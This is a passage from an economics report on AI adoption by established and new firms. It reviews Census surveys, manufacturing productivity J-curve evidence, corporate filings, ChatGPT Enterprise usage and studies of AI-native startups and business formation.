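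Jin and McElheran studied plants that had already opened, so their results concern survival rather than entry. Evidence on entry comes from research on venture capitalists, who finance young firms that might grow rapidly. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, argue that rented computing reduced the cost of testing a business idea. Investors responded by giving small sums and limited supervision to more start-ups, and later abandoned many of them.

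Suppose a start-up has a one-in-ten chance of success, and a first test costs $5 million. An investor with $10 million can test two start-ups. If the test costs $500,000, the same investor can test twenty and put more money into those that do well. The chance that at least one succeeds rises from 19 percent to 88 percent, although each start-up's chance is still one in ten.

This works only where a cheap test reveals whether the idea is good. Ewens and colleagues found that innovation shifted towards businesses that could be tested this way and away from complex technologies, where early tests cost more and reveal less. Cheaper computing greatly reduced the cost of starting a website, but did little to reduce the cost of developing a new drug or an aircraft engine.

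Klenow and Li begin by observing that the entry rate of new American firms had been falling while large firms gained market share. Cheaper computing did not reverse this long, economy-wide decline in entry, though the decline might have been steeper without rented computing.

### What job flows show about the whole economy

The studies by Garcia-Macia and colleagues and by Klenow and Li cover the whole American economy in these decades. Both use employment as an indirect measure of innovation, because no census records how much each firm's products have improved. If customers prefer a firm's improved product, the firm should sell more and need more workers.

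Garcia-Macia and colleagues used data from 1983 to 2013 and distinguished three sources of growth. A firm can improve its own product, create an entirely new one, or replace a competitor's product with a better one, which is called creative destruction. Creative destruction can come from both incumbents and entrants.

These sources should produce different patterns in employment. Suppose a firm has 100 workers, spread equally over five products. If it improves one product by 10 percent, and sales respond as in the earlier example of plant quality, it needs about four more workers. If a competitor takes over one product, the firm loses 20 workers at once. If creative destruction were the main source, many firms would therefore suddenly grow or shrink a lot.

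The actual data had fewer extreme changes than such an economy would produce, so Garcia-Macia and colleagues concluded that incumbents' improvements to their own products mattered more than creative destruction. This inference could be wrong if firms hire and dismiss people slowly, which would also make sudden changes rarer.

Klenow and Li tracked firms and their plants from 1982 to 2013, measuring how often each firm opened and closed plants, how large those plants were, and how fast the surviving ones grew. This method attributes more productivity growth to young firms because it counts their growth as well as their size. Large established firms employed a quarter of workers but produced a tenth of productivity growth. Firms aged five or under contributed more than seven times as much per worker.

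Klenow and Li nevertheless agree with Garcia-Macia and colleagues that most growth came from firms improving their own products. The table combines their rounded figures for firms of different ages with those for the sources of growth. Firms in their first year had no existing products to improve, and the remaining entries follow by arithmetic:

| Percent of all growth | New products and creative destruction | Improving own products | Total |
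|---|---|---|---|
| Firms in their first year | 33 | 0 | 33 |
| Other firms aged five or under | 0 to 7 | 10 to 17 | 17 |
| Older firms | 0 to 7 | 43 to 50 | 50 |
| All firms | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Growth came mainly from improvements to existing products, and older firms made most of those improvements. Brand-new firms produced most of the growth from other sources, so young firms supplied about half of the total.

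The two studies still differ on how much young firms contributed. Klenow and Li's data are more detailed, but their method may credit young firms with too much, because it attributes all of a plant's growth to better quality. Garcia-Macia and colleagues infer the contribution of young firms from those firms' modest share of employment. This could credit young firms with too little, because a small firm that is improving quickly has few workers at first.

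Neither study shows how much of this growth came from computers or the internet, and its timing is only a rough clue. American productivity growth rose for about ten years around the turn of the century, while businesses were going online, and then slowed. Klenow and Li attribute most of both changes to older firms, although young firms supplied a large share of growth throughout the three decades.

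## AI in established firms, 2017 to 2026

Some established firms were using AI well before OpenAI released the general-purpose chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The earlier systems did narrower tasks, such as inspecting products through a camera, recognizing speech or predicting when a machine would fail. The US Census Bureau asked firms about these systems in large surveys and linked the answers to its own records, so researchers can compare firms of different sizes and ages. Researchers already have good evidence on who uses the newer systems, but much less on whether firms have reorganized around them.

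### Counting firms and counting workers

In 2018, the Census Bureau asked 850,000 firms whether they had used any of five technologies in production during the previous year: machine learning, machine vision, natural language processing, voice recognition, and automated guided vehicles, which carry goods around factories and warehouses without a driver. About 69 percent replied. After weighting the answers to represent more than four million American firms, *AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2023) estimates that 5.8 percent had used at least one.

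That figure gives a café and a car manufacturer equal weight. Weighting firms by employment raises the share to 18.2 percent. The two measures can differ greatly because large firms are rare but employ many people. Suppose 99 firms have 10 workers each and one firm has 110. If only the large firm uses AI, adoption is 1 percent by firms but 10 percent by employment. The employment-weighted figure is the share of workers whose employer uses AI, and most of those workers may never use it themselves.

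Most firms with more than 5,000 employees used some AI in 2017, and over a quarter of the very largest used it intensively. One likely reason is that a large firm could spread the high cost of training an AI system over more output, as a large flour mill could with the cost of a steam engine.

McElheran and colleagues found that, among firms of similar size in the same industry and state, the oldest were 1 to 2 percentage points less likely to use AI than those younger than their industry's median age. The gap by size was much larger, with firms in the top 1 percent of their industry by employment nearly 9 points more likely to use AI than firms in the bottom half.

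Younger firms' lead of 1 or 2 percentage points is not trivial when the average rate of AI use is under 6 percent, and it is consistent with older firms facing higher switching costs. But a large old firm was still far more likely to use AI than a small new one. Firms that bought cloud services were also 5 points more likely to use AI than similar firms that did not, which suggests that completing one conversion made the next one easier. The survey covers a single year, so it cannot show whether firms adopted cloud services or AI first.

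### Why productivity can fall before it rises

A firm that adopts a new technology successfully may look less productive at first. Suppose a factory's 100 workers make 1,000 units a week, and the owner takes ten of them off the line for a year to redesign the work and train the others. Output falls to 900 while the payroll stays the same, so measured productivity drops by 10 percent. If the redesign then lets each worker make 12 units a week instead of 10, the full workforce makes 1,200. This dip followed by a rise past the starting point is called the productivity J-curve, after its shape on a graph.

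Part of the dip can be measurement error. The ten workers produced a better way of running the factory, which is as much an investment as a new machine, but official statistics do not count it as output. Later, the redesign helps produce goods but is still not counted as capital, so productivity looks higher than it is.

The rest of the dip is a real loss. Staff make mistakes with the new system, machines stand idle, and managers may keep the old process running in case the new one fails. This part matters more for whether an established firm converts, because it can lead managers to give up or even put the firm out of business.

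### The dip in American factories

The most detailed evidence comes from McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*. They helped the Census Bureau write questions on AI for a 2021 survey of manufacturing plants. The response rate was 68 percent. The average plant in their sample was 29 years old and had about 170 employees. About 23 percent of plants used some form of AI, though most of those used it for only a small part of their work.

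Plant managers also explained what prevented or delayed their use of AI. About 43 percent named cost, 28 percent had trouble finding a use for it, and 12 percent lacked expertise. Only about 1 percent named uncertainty about government regulation or industry standards.

McElheran and colleagues combined the answers into an index of how widely each plant used AI. They then estimated how productivity changed when the index was one standard deviation higher, a standard deviation being a common measure of how much plants differ from one another. They made three comparisons:

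| Comparison | Difference in multifactor productivity |
|---|---|
| Plants in 2021, adjusted for equipment, staff and management | 1.3% lower |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | About 2% lower |
| Plants in 2021 that used more AI because they had the expertise | About 44% lower |

In the first comparison, plants with more AI appeared to do better until McElheran and colleagues accounted for size and industry. The advantage then disappeared, and it became a loss once they also accounted for management practices and equipment. Well-managed plants are more likely to buy new technology and to be productive regardless, so any remaining bias of this kind would make AI look better than it was.

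The second comparison followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms and assumed that none used AI in 2012. Like Damron's study of cotton mills, it cannot rule out the effects of other changes firms made during the same years.

The third comparison is meant to approximate an experiment. Plants whose managers did not name a lack of AI expertise as a barrier used slightly more AI than other plants. If expertise affects productivity only by leading a plant to use AI, any productivity gap between the two groups must come from AI. The result applies to plants that adopted AI because they happened to have the expertise. McElheran and colleagues estimate that these plants make up about 3 percent of the sample. They were much less likely than average to have digitized most of their information, so they may have been poorly prepared to use AI.

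This method divides a gap in productivity by a small difference in AI use, so even a slight direct link between expertise and productivity would distort the result considerably. McElheran and colleagues checked for such a link in two groups of plants where expertise did not increase AI use: those that made custom orders and those whose owner had no other plant. They found no significant productivity gap in either group. This makes a direct link less likely, but the losses of 1 to 2 percent are still a better guide to the typical plant. The abstract of the Census Bureau's edition of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025) describes the evidence as causal, while the December 2025 revision more cautiously presents the third comparison as one piece of evidence among several.

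The losses seem to reflect more than measurement problems. Plants that used more AI because they had the expertise also held more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut their workforce. The industry has spent decades trying to reduce its stock of half-finished goods, so an increase is a sign of disruption.

Firms that had adopted AI by 2017 and were still operating in 2021 grew faster over those four years in sales, employment and output per worker. Greater AI use was associated with employment growth of 0.8 percent, while employment across manufacturing fell by 1.5 percent. This growth is the rising part of the J-curve, but the figures leave out firms that adopted AI and then closed. The data also do not record when each firm adopted AI, so they cannot show how long the dip lasted or when the gains outweighed it.

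### Older plants lost more

The losses were concentrated in plants at least 25 years old. The third method gives a loss of 68 percent for these plants, but this estimate is subject to the same doubts as the 44 percent for all plants. The comparison of firms over time also showed worse results for older firms. When McElheran and colleagues allowed the effect of AI to vary with a firm's age, it was positive for the youngest firms and worsened with age. Older firms also gained less in the four years that followed.

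Atkeson and Kehoe could only infer from plant size how much know-how plants lose when they change technology. The 2021 survey gives more direct evidence of this loss. Old plants that used more AI had dropped some of their established management practices, especially those that involved ordinary workers. Fewer workers reviewed the plant's performance figures, and fewer knew its production targets. These routines had helped managers learn about problems from production workers.

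McElheran and colleagues combined this change with earlier estimates of how good management affects productivity and concluded that it would lower productivity by about 32 percent. They describe this as roughly half of the 68 percent loss, but the share is closer to a third because successive losses multiply. A plant that lost 32 percent of its productivity would have to lose more than half of the remainder to reach a total loss of 68 percent.

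Losses were smaller at firms that aimed to grow by entering new markets, and at plants that made a few products in a continuous flow, where an AI system has many similar cases to learn from. McElheran and colleagues also estimate that plants without AI became about 40 percent more productive per worker when other plants in the same firm used it. That figure again comes from the third method, but even a much smaller benefit would give a firm with many plants a reason to keep using AI after poor early results at one of them.

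An established firm might avoid part of the loss by introducing AI in a new plant, as retail chains did when they put new methods into new branches, but McElheran and colleagues did not test this. Their results concern systems that predict and inspect in a sector where a mistake can stop a production line, so they may have little bearing on an office that starts using a chatbot.

### AI use in 2026

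The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey goes to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that in September 2023, 3.7 percent of businesses said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. The share had reached about 10 percent by late 2025.

In November 2025, the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A restaurant that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. The measured rate jumped to between 17 and 18 percent, so the figures from before and after the change do not form a single trend.

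Under the new question, the share of businesses using AI rose from 17.3 percent in early November 2025 to 24.6 percent in the two weeks ending 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page of charts by the healthcare consultancy Kent Applied.

Large firms still use AI more than smaller ones. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison averaged the latest six rounds of the survey by size of business. He found that 40.7 percent of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 33.5 percent of those with 100 to 249, 27.9 percent of those with 50 to 99 and 23.8 percent of those with 20 to 49. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* gives a lower figure for the largest group, about 37 percent between December 2025 and May 2026.

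However, the lead of large firms has shrunk in relative terms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, estimates that 18 percent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32 percent when weighted by employment. The weighted share was less than twice the unweighted share, compared with about three times in 2017. The 2017 survey covered a narrower set of uses, which may explain part of the change. The change is also consistent with AI having become cheap to start using, since a small firm can subscribe to a chatbot without training its own system.

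The Census Bureau publishes these results by firm size, industry and place, but not by firm age. The best recent evidence on age is *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69 percent of firms used AI and that younger and more productive firms were more likely to use it. The 2017 result also showed higher use among younger firms, though the two surveys measured use differently.

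Estimates of overall use range from about a quarter of American businesses to more than two-thirds of the firms in the four countries. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September 2026. That figure appears to be based on customers of Ramp, which provides payment cards and bill-paying software, and they are not a representative sample. The Census Bureau's survey covers businesses of every size, including the many tiny ones that use little technology, but only about one in ten replied when it asked its most detailed questions on AI.

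Workers can also use AI when their employer does not report it. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) reports that about 18 percent of firms reported using AI at the end of 2025, while about 41 percent of individuals used generative AI for work. Some of this gap exists because a large firm counts as one firm but has many employees. Some of the rest probably comes from employees who use a chatbot without telling their managers.

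Most firms have seen little effect so far. Nine in ten executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not changed employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years, and the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Tabarrok notes that 95.7 percent of businesses in the Census Bureau's survey reported no effect on their number of employees. If these firms were in the initial dip of a productivity J-curve, more of them should have noticed a loss. It seems more likely that most had not yet begun to reorganize.

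### What large companies tell their investors

In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how deeply companies use AI. The S&P 500 is an index of about 500 of the largest companies listed on American stock exchanges. Each company files an annual report with the government, and the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements in it. Yu and colleagues extracted the paragraphs about AI from the reports for 2016 to 2025 and had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini model score each company from 1 to 5.

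A company scores 1 if it mentions no current use of AI and 2 if it is exploring AI or preparing for it. It scores 3 if it uses AI in particular products or processes but does not emphasize any financial effect in its report. It scores 4 if it uses AI in production and expects it to save money or bring in revenue, and 5 if AI is embedded across the business and central to its strategy and financial performance. In the reports for 2024, the retailer Best Buy scored 2 for training its staff in AI, the delivery company FedEx scored 4, and Meta, which owns Facebook, scored 5.

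The share of companies that scored 4 or 5 rose from 5 percent in 2022 to 21 percent in 2025, and 11 percent scored 5. Technology companies made up about two-thirds of those with the top score. The table shows the scores for some industries in 2025, as percentages of the companies in each:

| Industry | 1: no use mentioned | 2: exploring | 3: in some products or processes | 4: in production | 5: embedded |
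|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and services | 0 | 0 | 23 | 7 | 70 |
| Technology hardware | 5 | 5 | 24 | 24 | 43 |
| Diversified financial companies | 2 | 7 | 61 | 22 | 7 |
| Healthcare equipment and services | 6 | 11 | 51 | 26 | 6 |
| Retailing | 24 | 12 | 53 | 6 | 6 |
| Banks | 8 | 0 | 85 | 8 | 0 |
| Utilities | 48 | 13 | 35 | 3 | 0 |
| Materials | 37 | 26 | 37 | 0 | 0 |

Whether banks count as AI adopters depends on the definition of adoption. Nearly all of them reported using AI in some product or process, but none had embedded it across the business. A survey that asked only whether they used AI would place them close to the software companies.

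Technology companies' lead is harder to interpret because many of them sell AI. When Meta calls AI central to its strategy, it is partly describing its products, and the score does not separate these from changes in how its staff work. The figures for banks, retailers and hospital suppliers are therefore a better guide to how far AI has changed the firms that buy it.

Across industries, the scores agree fairly well with the Census Bureau's survey, with a correlation of 0.76 (1 would be perfect agreement). But companies choose what to emphasize in their annual reports, and even a true statement can make AI seem more prominent than it is in a company's daily work.

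Yu and colleagues also looked for a J-curve in profits. Outside the technology sector, a company's profit margin was about 3 percentage points lower at a score of 3 than at a score of 1, and about 13 points higher at a score of 5. This pattern resembles a J, though very few companies outside technology had reached the top score. The dip was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for sector-wide changes in each year, but the gain at the top remained.

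The horizontal axis of this J also measures the stage of adoption, not time. Some companies with a score of 3 may stay there. Companies that were becoming more profitable for other reasons may also have had more money to spend on AI, and Yu and colleagues present the results as associations only. They found no link between AI adoption and revenue per employee, so the higher margins are not evidence that AI made workers more productive.

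### What employees do with ChatGPT

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines records of what employees do with AI, rather than the plans companies describe in annual reports. The records come from ChatGPT Enterprise, a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to organizations for their staff. All five researchers worked for OpenAI, as employees or paid contractors. They sorted messages by task automatically, and no researcher read individual customers' messages.

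The amount of text that ChatGPT produced for these customers grew to seven times its June 2025 level by March 2026. Among organizations that were already customers in June 2025, it grew to four times that level. Total use therefore increased by six times the starting amount and the existing customers' use by three times, so they accounted for about half of the growth.

To see who adopts, Chatterji and colleagues compared a sample of American public companies that had ChatGPT Enterprise with others that did not. The typical adopter was much larger:

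| Median in 2024 | Adopters | Other public companies |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2,275 million | $210 million |
| Employees | 2,934 | 424 |
| Research and development spending | $113 million | $10 million |

Some of the other companies may use AI from OpenAI's competitors, which would make the real differences between users and non-users harder to see. In earlier years, adopters had also spent more per employee on research and on general running costs such as management, sales and training. Economists use the latter as a rough measure of an organization's capability. The pattern fits co-invention, since a company with more experience developing products and procedures should find it easier to devise uses for AI.

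Large companies were more likely to adopt the product but used it less per employee once they had it. After the single decision to buy access for a whole company, getting thousands of people to change how they work takes many more decisions.

Chatterji and colleagues then examined use within organizations six months after they had adopted the product. At the average organization, managers and directors made up about 24 percent of weekly users, and engineers and other technical staff about 11 percent. Early-career workers were the heaviest users, sending eight or nine more messages a week than the average user in the same organization, while executives sent fewer. The records do not include how many people held each kind of job, so the share of managers or junior staff who used ChatGPT at all cannot be calculated from them.

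More than half of weekly users asked ChatGPT for help with documents or technical writing at least once, and nearly half used it for programming and other technical computer work. Many also used it to draft messages, look up facts, plan projects or do legal and financial work. Staff in finance and insurance used it more for financial and tax questions than staff elsewhere, but the most common tasks were similar in every industry.

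Most of these are tasks that office workers already had. An employee who drafts a report in half the time may still send it to the same manager for the same approval, much as a mill could use an electric motor to turn its existing shafts. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that "adoption is only the beginning of deployment", because a firm still has to find valuable uses, fit them into its procedures and make them reliable. They counted messages, which cannot show whether firms have done any of this.

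The sample may also overstate how long organizations keep using ChatGPT Enterprise, because the analysis of jobs and tasks included only those still active on it six months after adopting it. The financial comparison covers only public companies, so it does not show how established firms compare with start-ups, including those founded around AI.

### What lowers the cost of converting

An established firm that adopts AI pays to access it, connect it to existing systems, and reorganize the work. The price of access has become much less of an obstacle. Yu and colleagues found no clear link between AI adoption and capital spending, except at a few technology giants that build data centres. They suggest that most companies rent AI as they need it and count the cost as a running expense. In the steam simulations, a low initial cost sped up adoption, though mainly through new firms.

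AI may also reduce the cost of connecting new systems to old ones by doing some of the work. In *From the firm- to the application-level*, Castellacci (2026) describes how the consulting firm KPMG used AI to help clients move from one version of their business software to another. These migrations are slow and risky because each client has usually altered the software to suit its own procedures. In 2025 KPMG gave an AI assistant sold by SAP, a large maker of business software, access to 200,000 pages of records from past migrations. The assistant could then use KPMG's experience of which alterations tended to break and which changes were safe.

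Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about ninety minutes a day. One published success is weak evidence of what other firms would save. But if such savings are common, they would make it easier to replace the kind of complicated software that kept many organizations on mainframes in the 1990s.

Rewriting software is still easier than changing an organization. Engineers can run the old and new programs on the same data, compare the results and correct the differences before anyone depends on the new one. If it fails anyway, they can often restore the old version. A company cannot test two ways of organizing its staff on the same customers in the same week. Much of what its employees know is not written down, and some of them may lose pay, status or their jobs. The old arrangement is also hard to restore once experienced people have left. Older factories that adopted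 AI, for example, lost routines that drew on workers' knowledge, and better software would not obviously have prevented that.

Castellacci expects firms to face the lowest adjustment costs when they copy an established use of AI. Finding a new use for a purchased system, a form of co-invention, requires more reorganization and a good understanding of the business. The benefit is also harder to demonstrate when the aim is to increase sales or make discoveries than when it is to cut costs. Firms therefore have reason to begin with small savings in existing work. Castellacci cites research by Bresnahan, Greenstein and Yin which found that truly new uses were rare but the most valuable.

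An established firm's history can also help it adopt AI. KPMG's competitors can buy the same assistant from SAP but not KPMG's records of past migrations, and a new firm would have no such records of its own. To make the records useful, KPMG first had to work out which of three million documents were worth giving to the assistant.

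## New firms built around AI, 2022 to 2026

A new firm has no records of past work to give an AI system, but it also has no old software or procedures to replace. The generative AI that became widely available in 2022 produces text, images and computer code on request, and a founder can start using it for the price of a monthly subscription. AI would spread through new firms, as a cheap technology did in the steam simulations, only if many of them opened, worked differently from older firms, and won a substantial share of the market.

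### New firms in China after ChatGPT

Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI as "Co-founder"*, studied official records of 12.8 million firms registered in China between 2021 and 2024, excluding self-employed people registered as household businesses. They divided the mainland into 166,156 hexagonal cells of about 5 square kilometres and counted the new firms in each cell for each quarter.

They expected AI to matter most where people already understood it. In 10,183 cells, about 6 percent of the total, somebody had applied for at least one AI patent between 2010 and 2019. Cai and colleagues compared these cells with others in the same city, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022:

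```
New firms = β × (after ChatGPT × earlier AI patents)
            + cell-and-season effect + city-and-quarter effect + error
```

The cell-and-season effect removes each cell's usual seasonal pattern and any lasting differences between cells. The city-and-quarter effect removes anything that affected a whole city at once, such as a local recession. β is then the number of extra firms per quarter in a cell with AI patents.

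The estimate of β is 5.0 extra firms per cell per quarter. Across 10,183 cells and eight quarters, that is about 410,000 extra firms, or 6 percent of all firms registered after ChatGPT's release. Cells with AI patents gained 7.7 small firms a quarter and lost 3.1 larger ones. A small firm is one with less than 1 million yuan of registered capital, the sum its owners commit to invest. Retailing gained the most firms, followed by business services. Firms whose business descriptions suggested that they would apply AI accounted for about 3.3 of the 5.0 extra firms, and those involved in developing it accounted for 0.8.

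Among the new firms, the average number of shareholders fell by 1.4 percent and the average number of executives by 0.8 percent. Founders who had started another firm in the previous three years became slightly less common. These changes fit the idea that AI can do some of a business partner's work, but they are very small.

The records do not show whether a new firm used AI. ChatGPT was not officially available in mainland China, although people reached it through foreign accounts and Chinese companies soon released substitutes. The argument that AI had an effect therefore depends on the comparison between cells, which has several weaknesses.

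Because β counts firms, ordinary growth in busy districts can look like an effect of AI. If registrations rose by 10 percent everywhere, a cell that usually had 60 new firms a quarter would gain six and a cell with ten would gain one. The comparison would show a gap of five even if AI had no effect. Cai and colleagues checked for this by relabelling the cells that had been busier before 2019 than their AI patents would predict. The effect on small firms fell from 7.7 to 1.2, which is evidence against ordinary growth as the explanation. But the test is not decisive, because the relabelled group contained half of all cells, including many quiet ones. When they limited the influence of extreme values, β fell to 3.7 or 2.5, depending on the method. At 2.5, the extra firms would be about 3 percent of registrations instead of 6.

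Government support could also explain the result. Several Chinese cities began subsidizing digital start-ups in 2023, and the city-and-quarter effect would not control for a subsidy limited to a single technology park. The result held when each AI cell was compared with the five nearest cells that had no AI patents, but a subsidized park would still differ from neighbours that did not receive the subsidy. A founder who chose an office near AI companies instead of one a few kilometres away would also raise β without adding to the number of firms in China.

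The shift from large to small firms is harder to interpret than the total because China changed its company law at the end of 2023 to require owners to pay in their registered capital within five years. This gave founders a reason unrelated to AI to register less capital.

### Many applications, few employers

The most current evidence for the United States comes from applications for the federal tax number that a business needs to pay staff. The Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics Press Release* of November 2026 reports 501,609 applications in October. Duprey (2026), in *Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month*, calculates that the monthly average since January 2025 has been about 70 percent higher than in 2018 and 2019.

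Very few of these applicants are about to employ anyone. Only 34,131 of October's applicants, or 6.8 percent, said they planned to pay wages, and the Census Bureau expects 27,867, or 5.6 percent, to have a payroll within a year. According to Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom* (2026), the stock exchange company Nasdaq found that applications from one-person businesses had risen by more than 20 percent since early 2025, while those from likely employers had hardly changed. Nearly half of the growth in one-person applications came from industries that use a lot of AI, such as technology and finance. However, changes to tax rules had also pushed people who sell on sites such as Etsy and eBay to register as businesses.

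Counts of firms that actually opened come out much later. According to a newspaper report excerpted on the links page skybrian, about half a million American businesses formed in 2023, slightly fewer than in 2022, and no later figure was available. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has since counted 323,000 new establishments, with 949,000 jobs, in the first quarter of 2026, but these include new branches of old firms. The Richmond Fed points out that applications and new establishments have usually risen and fallen together. That relationship may weaken if more applicants intend to work alone.

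Comparing industries gives some indication of how much AI contributed to the increase. Gallacher (2026), in *Firm Entry and AI Exposure*, ranked 19 broad sectors by how much of their work AI could affect. Between October 2022 and March 2026, business applications generally grew faster in the more exposed sectors, rising 46 percent in professional services compared with 7 percent in construction. However, applications in finance, the most exposed sector, also rose only 7 percent. The pattern became persistent only in spring 2024, which fits a gradual effect of improving AI better than an immediate effect of ChatGPT. Among 83 narrower industries, the pattern appeared only when Gallacher gave larger industries more weight.

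*Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) found a larger effect using commercial records of individual firms from 2020 to 2024. It measured an industry's exposure to AI by how often people used Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for the tasks its workers do. After 2022, the number of new firms grew about 20 percent more in industries with above-average exposure than in the others. The increase was concentrated among firms that were small for their industry, and in places with little venture capital. The corresponding difference for business applications in broad sectors was only about 4 percent.

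Bena and colleagues measured the use of Claude in December 2024, at the end of the period they studied, so if many new software firms relied on Claude, they could have raised their own industry's measured exposure. This is less of a concern because the study's ranking of industries is similar to two others. A more serious problem is that the exposed industries mostly employ office workers, who could also work from home after the pandemic. In Gallacher's more detailed data, exposed industries were already attracting more applicants during the pandemic, before ChatGPT existed.

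Evidence from China and the United States suggests that AI has probably led more people to start businesses, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Many of the extra businesses have no employees, but AI is not necessarily the reason. In a survey described in Gusto's *2026 New Business Formation* (2026), new businesses that did not plan to hire mostly cited weak demand and costs, and ranked AI low among their reasons.

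### Startups with smaller teams

A new firm that depends on AI may still organize its work in a familiar way. Evidence on how these firms organize comes mostly from startups that raise money from investors. These startups usually intend to grow, so they are more likely than one-person shops to have kept their teams small by choice.

Kim and Koning (*AI-Native Firms*, 2026) compared AI-native startups with other startups founded in the same industry at about the same time. They used two samples from 2020 to 2024. The first was nearly 2,900 companies that joined Y Combinator, an American programme that invests in groups of very young startups. The second was tens of thousands of American companies that first raised venture capital in those years. They linked both samples to records of employees' jobs and seniority.

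According to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*, Kim and Koning mainly compared startups tagged as AI companies with other startups. The tag partly reflects how a company presents itself, and founders seeking investors in 2023 had good reason to mention AI. Kim and Koning therefore also used product descriptions and job advertisements to see how each company used AI.

| | AI-native startups compared with similar startups |
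|---|---|
| Number of employees | 25% lower |
| Engineers' share of staff | 13% higher |
| Senior workers' share of staff | 20% higher |
| Entry-level workers' share of staff | About 15% lower |
| Managers' share of staff | About 15% lower |
| Levels of seniority | About half a level fewer |
| Valuation | Similar |

The differences in staff shares are expressed in proportional terms. The entry-level share, for instance, was about four percentage points lower, which implies roughly 23 percent of staff instead of 27. In the Y Combinator sample, AI startups had about 13 workers on average and other startups had 42, but most of that gap disappears among startups in the same industry and year. In the broader sample, AI-native startups were only 12 percent smaller.

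Kim and Koning distinguish companies whose staff work with AI tools from companies that build AI into what they sell. Job advertisements at AI-native startups named tools such as the coding assistant Cursor 2.6 times as often as those at other companies, but naming these tools did not predict a smaller team once Kim and Koning controlled for other differences. Companies that built AI into their product had about ten fewer employees than similar companies that did not. One of them, FazeShift, sells software that sends invoices and collects payments. Its ten employees do work that would take a conventional supplier many more people.

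The gap was widest in services such as healthcare and media, where AI-native startups had about 30 percent as many staff as their peers. This may be partly because they sell something different. A company that employs tutors and one that sells an AI tutor can belong to the same industry, but a family may not consider the two services equally good. The second company's small staff shows that it can offer tutoring without employing tutors, but not that its pupils learn as much.

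New firms have no old procedures to replace, but their founders still have to work out where AI is useful. Like the early French cotton mills, they can learn from other firms. In *Mapping AI into Production*, an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups, INSEAD researchers told some of the startups how other companies had reorganized around AI. Those startups found 44 percent more uses for AI than the rest.

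### What a startup's valuation measures

Kim and Koning take similar valuations and smaller teams as a sign that AI-native startups create more value per employee. A startup's valuation is based on the price investors pay for a share of it. If they pay $2 million for a tenth of the company, its valuation is $20 million, even if it has no sales. Productivity depends on what a company produces now, but its valuation mainly reflects the profits investors hope for, and many investors in these years were enthusiastic about AI.

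The figures for the broader sample also suggest that investors' expectations matter. AI startups in that sample had valuations 76 percent higher per employee, according to HCAMag. They had 12 percent fewer employees, which alone would raise valuation per employee by only about 14 percent. Most of the difference must therefore come from higher total valuations, unless the startups with known valuations are unusual.

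Even sales per employee can be a misleading measure of efficiency when a company pays for AI models instead of more employees. Two startups might each sell $3 million of services a year. One spends $2 million on 20 employees, and the other spends $1 million on ten employees and $1 million on access to AI models. The second has twice the sales per employee, but both spend $2 million to produce the same sales.

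*Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) follows 94,789 American startups founded between 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT. They count as incumbents under this report's definitions, though very young ones. A startup would have cut employment by 8 percent if AI could perform or assist with all of its tasks. The average startup, with 31 percent of its tasks exposed, would have cut employment by about 2.5 percent. The cuts began within two quarters of ChatGPT's release and fell mainly on junior staff. They were largest at startups where a founder could write code.

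The more exposed startups were also about 20 percent more likely to reach the top quarter for sales per employee. Their programmers made 64 percent more contributions to shared code, but this is a weak measure of productivity now that AI can generate code so easily. The speed of the change suggests that a firm a few years old can convert much more easily than a 25-year-old factory.

Both studies cover an unusual group of companies. Y Combinator accepted about 600 startups a year, roughly one for every thousand new American businesses. Investors choose companies that might grow very fast, often in software, where AI is especially capable. AI can do less of the work of a new restaurant or building firm. Kim and Koning also compare startups only with other startups, so their results do not show how an AI-native firm differs from an established bank or law firm.

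### Whether the new firms displace old ones

To show that new firms are displacing old ones, researchers would need to know how much of an industry's sales has moved to the new firms. The evidence so far is mostly about jobs. Bena and colleagues found that in American industries more exposed to AI, employment in firms less than two years old rose by 7.4 percent relative to other industries, while employment in older firms did not change significantly.

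This does not rule out displacement, because very young firms employ so few people. If they had 3 percent of an industry's jobs, a 7.4 percent increase in their employment would add about 0.2 percent to the industry's total. Older firms could lose that many workers without researchers being able to detect it. An AI-native firm could also take a larger share of sales than of jobs, because it needs fewer people.

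Gupta and colleagues found that new startups replaced some older ones. In markets more exposed to AI, each defined as one industry in one state, about 6 percent more startups formed after ChatGPT's release, and the average startup became 4 percent smaller. The jobs in the new startups roughly offset those lost in the older ones. Investors had begun to invest smaller amounts in more startups, much as they did when cloud computing made it cheaper to test an idea. But these figures exclude the large companies that most startups would have to displace.

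Whether a startup threatens an incumbent depends on what it sells and to whom. A startup that sells contract-reading software to law firms helps them adopt AI, but it would compete with them if it used the software to serve clients itself. FazeShift competes with older suppliers of invoicing software, but it helps its customers, which may be very old companies, adopt AI.

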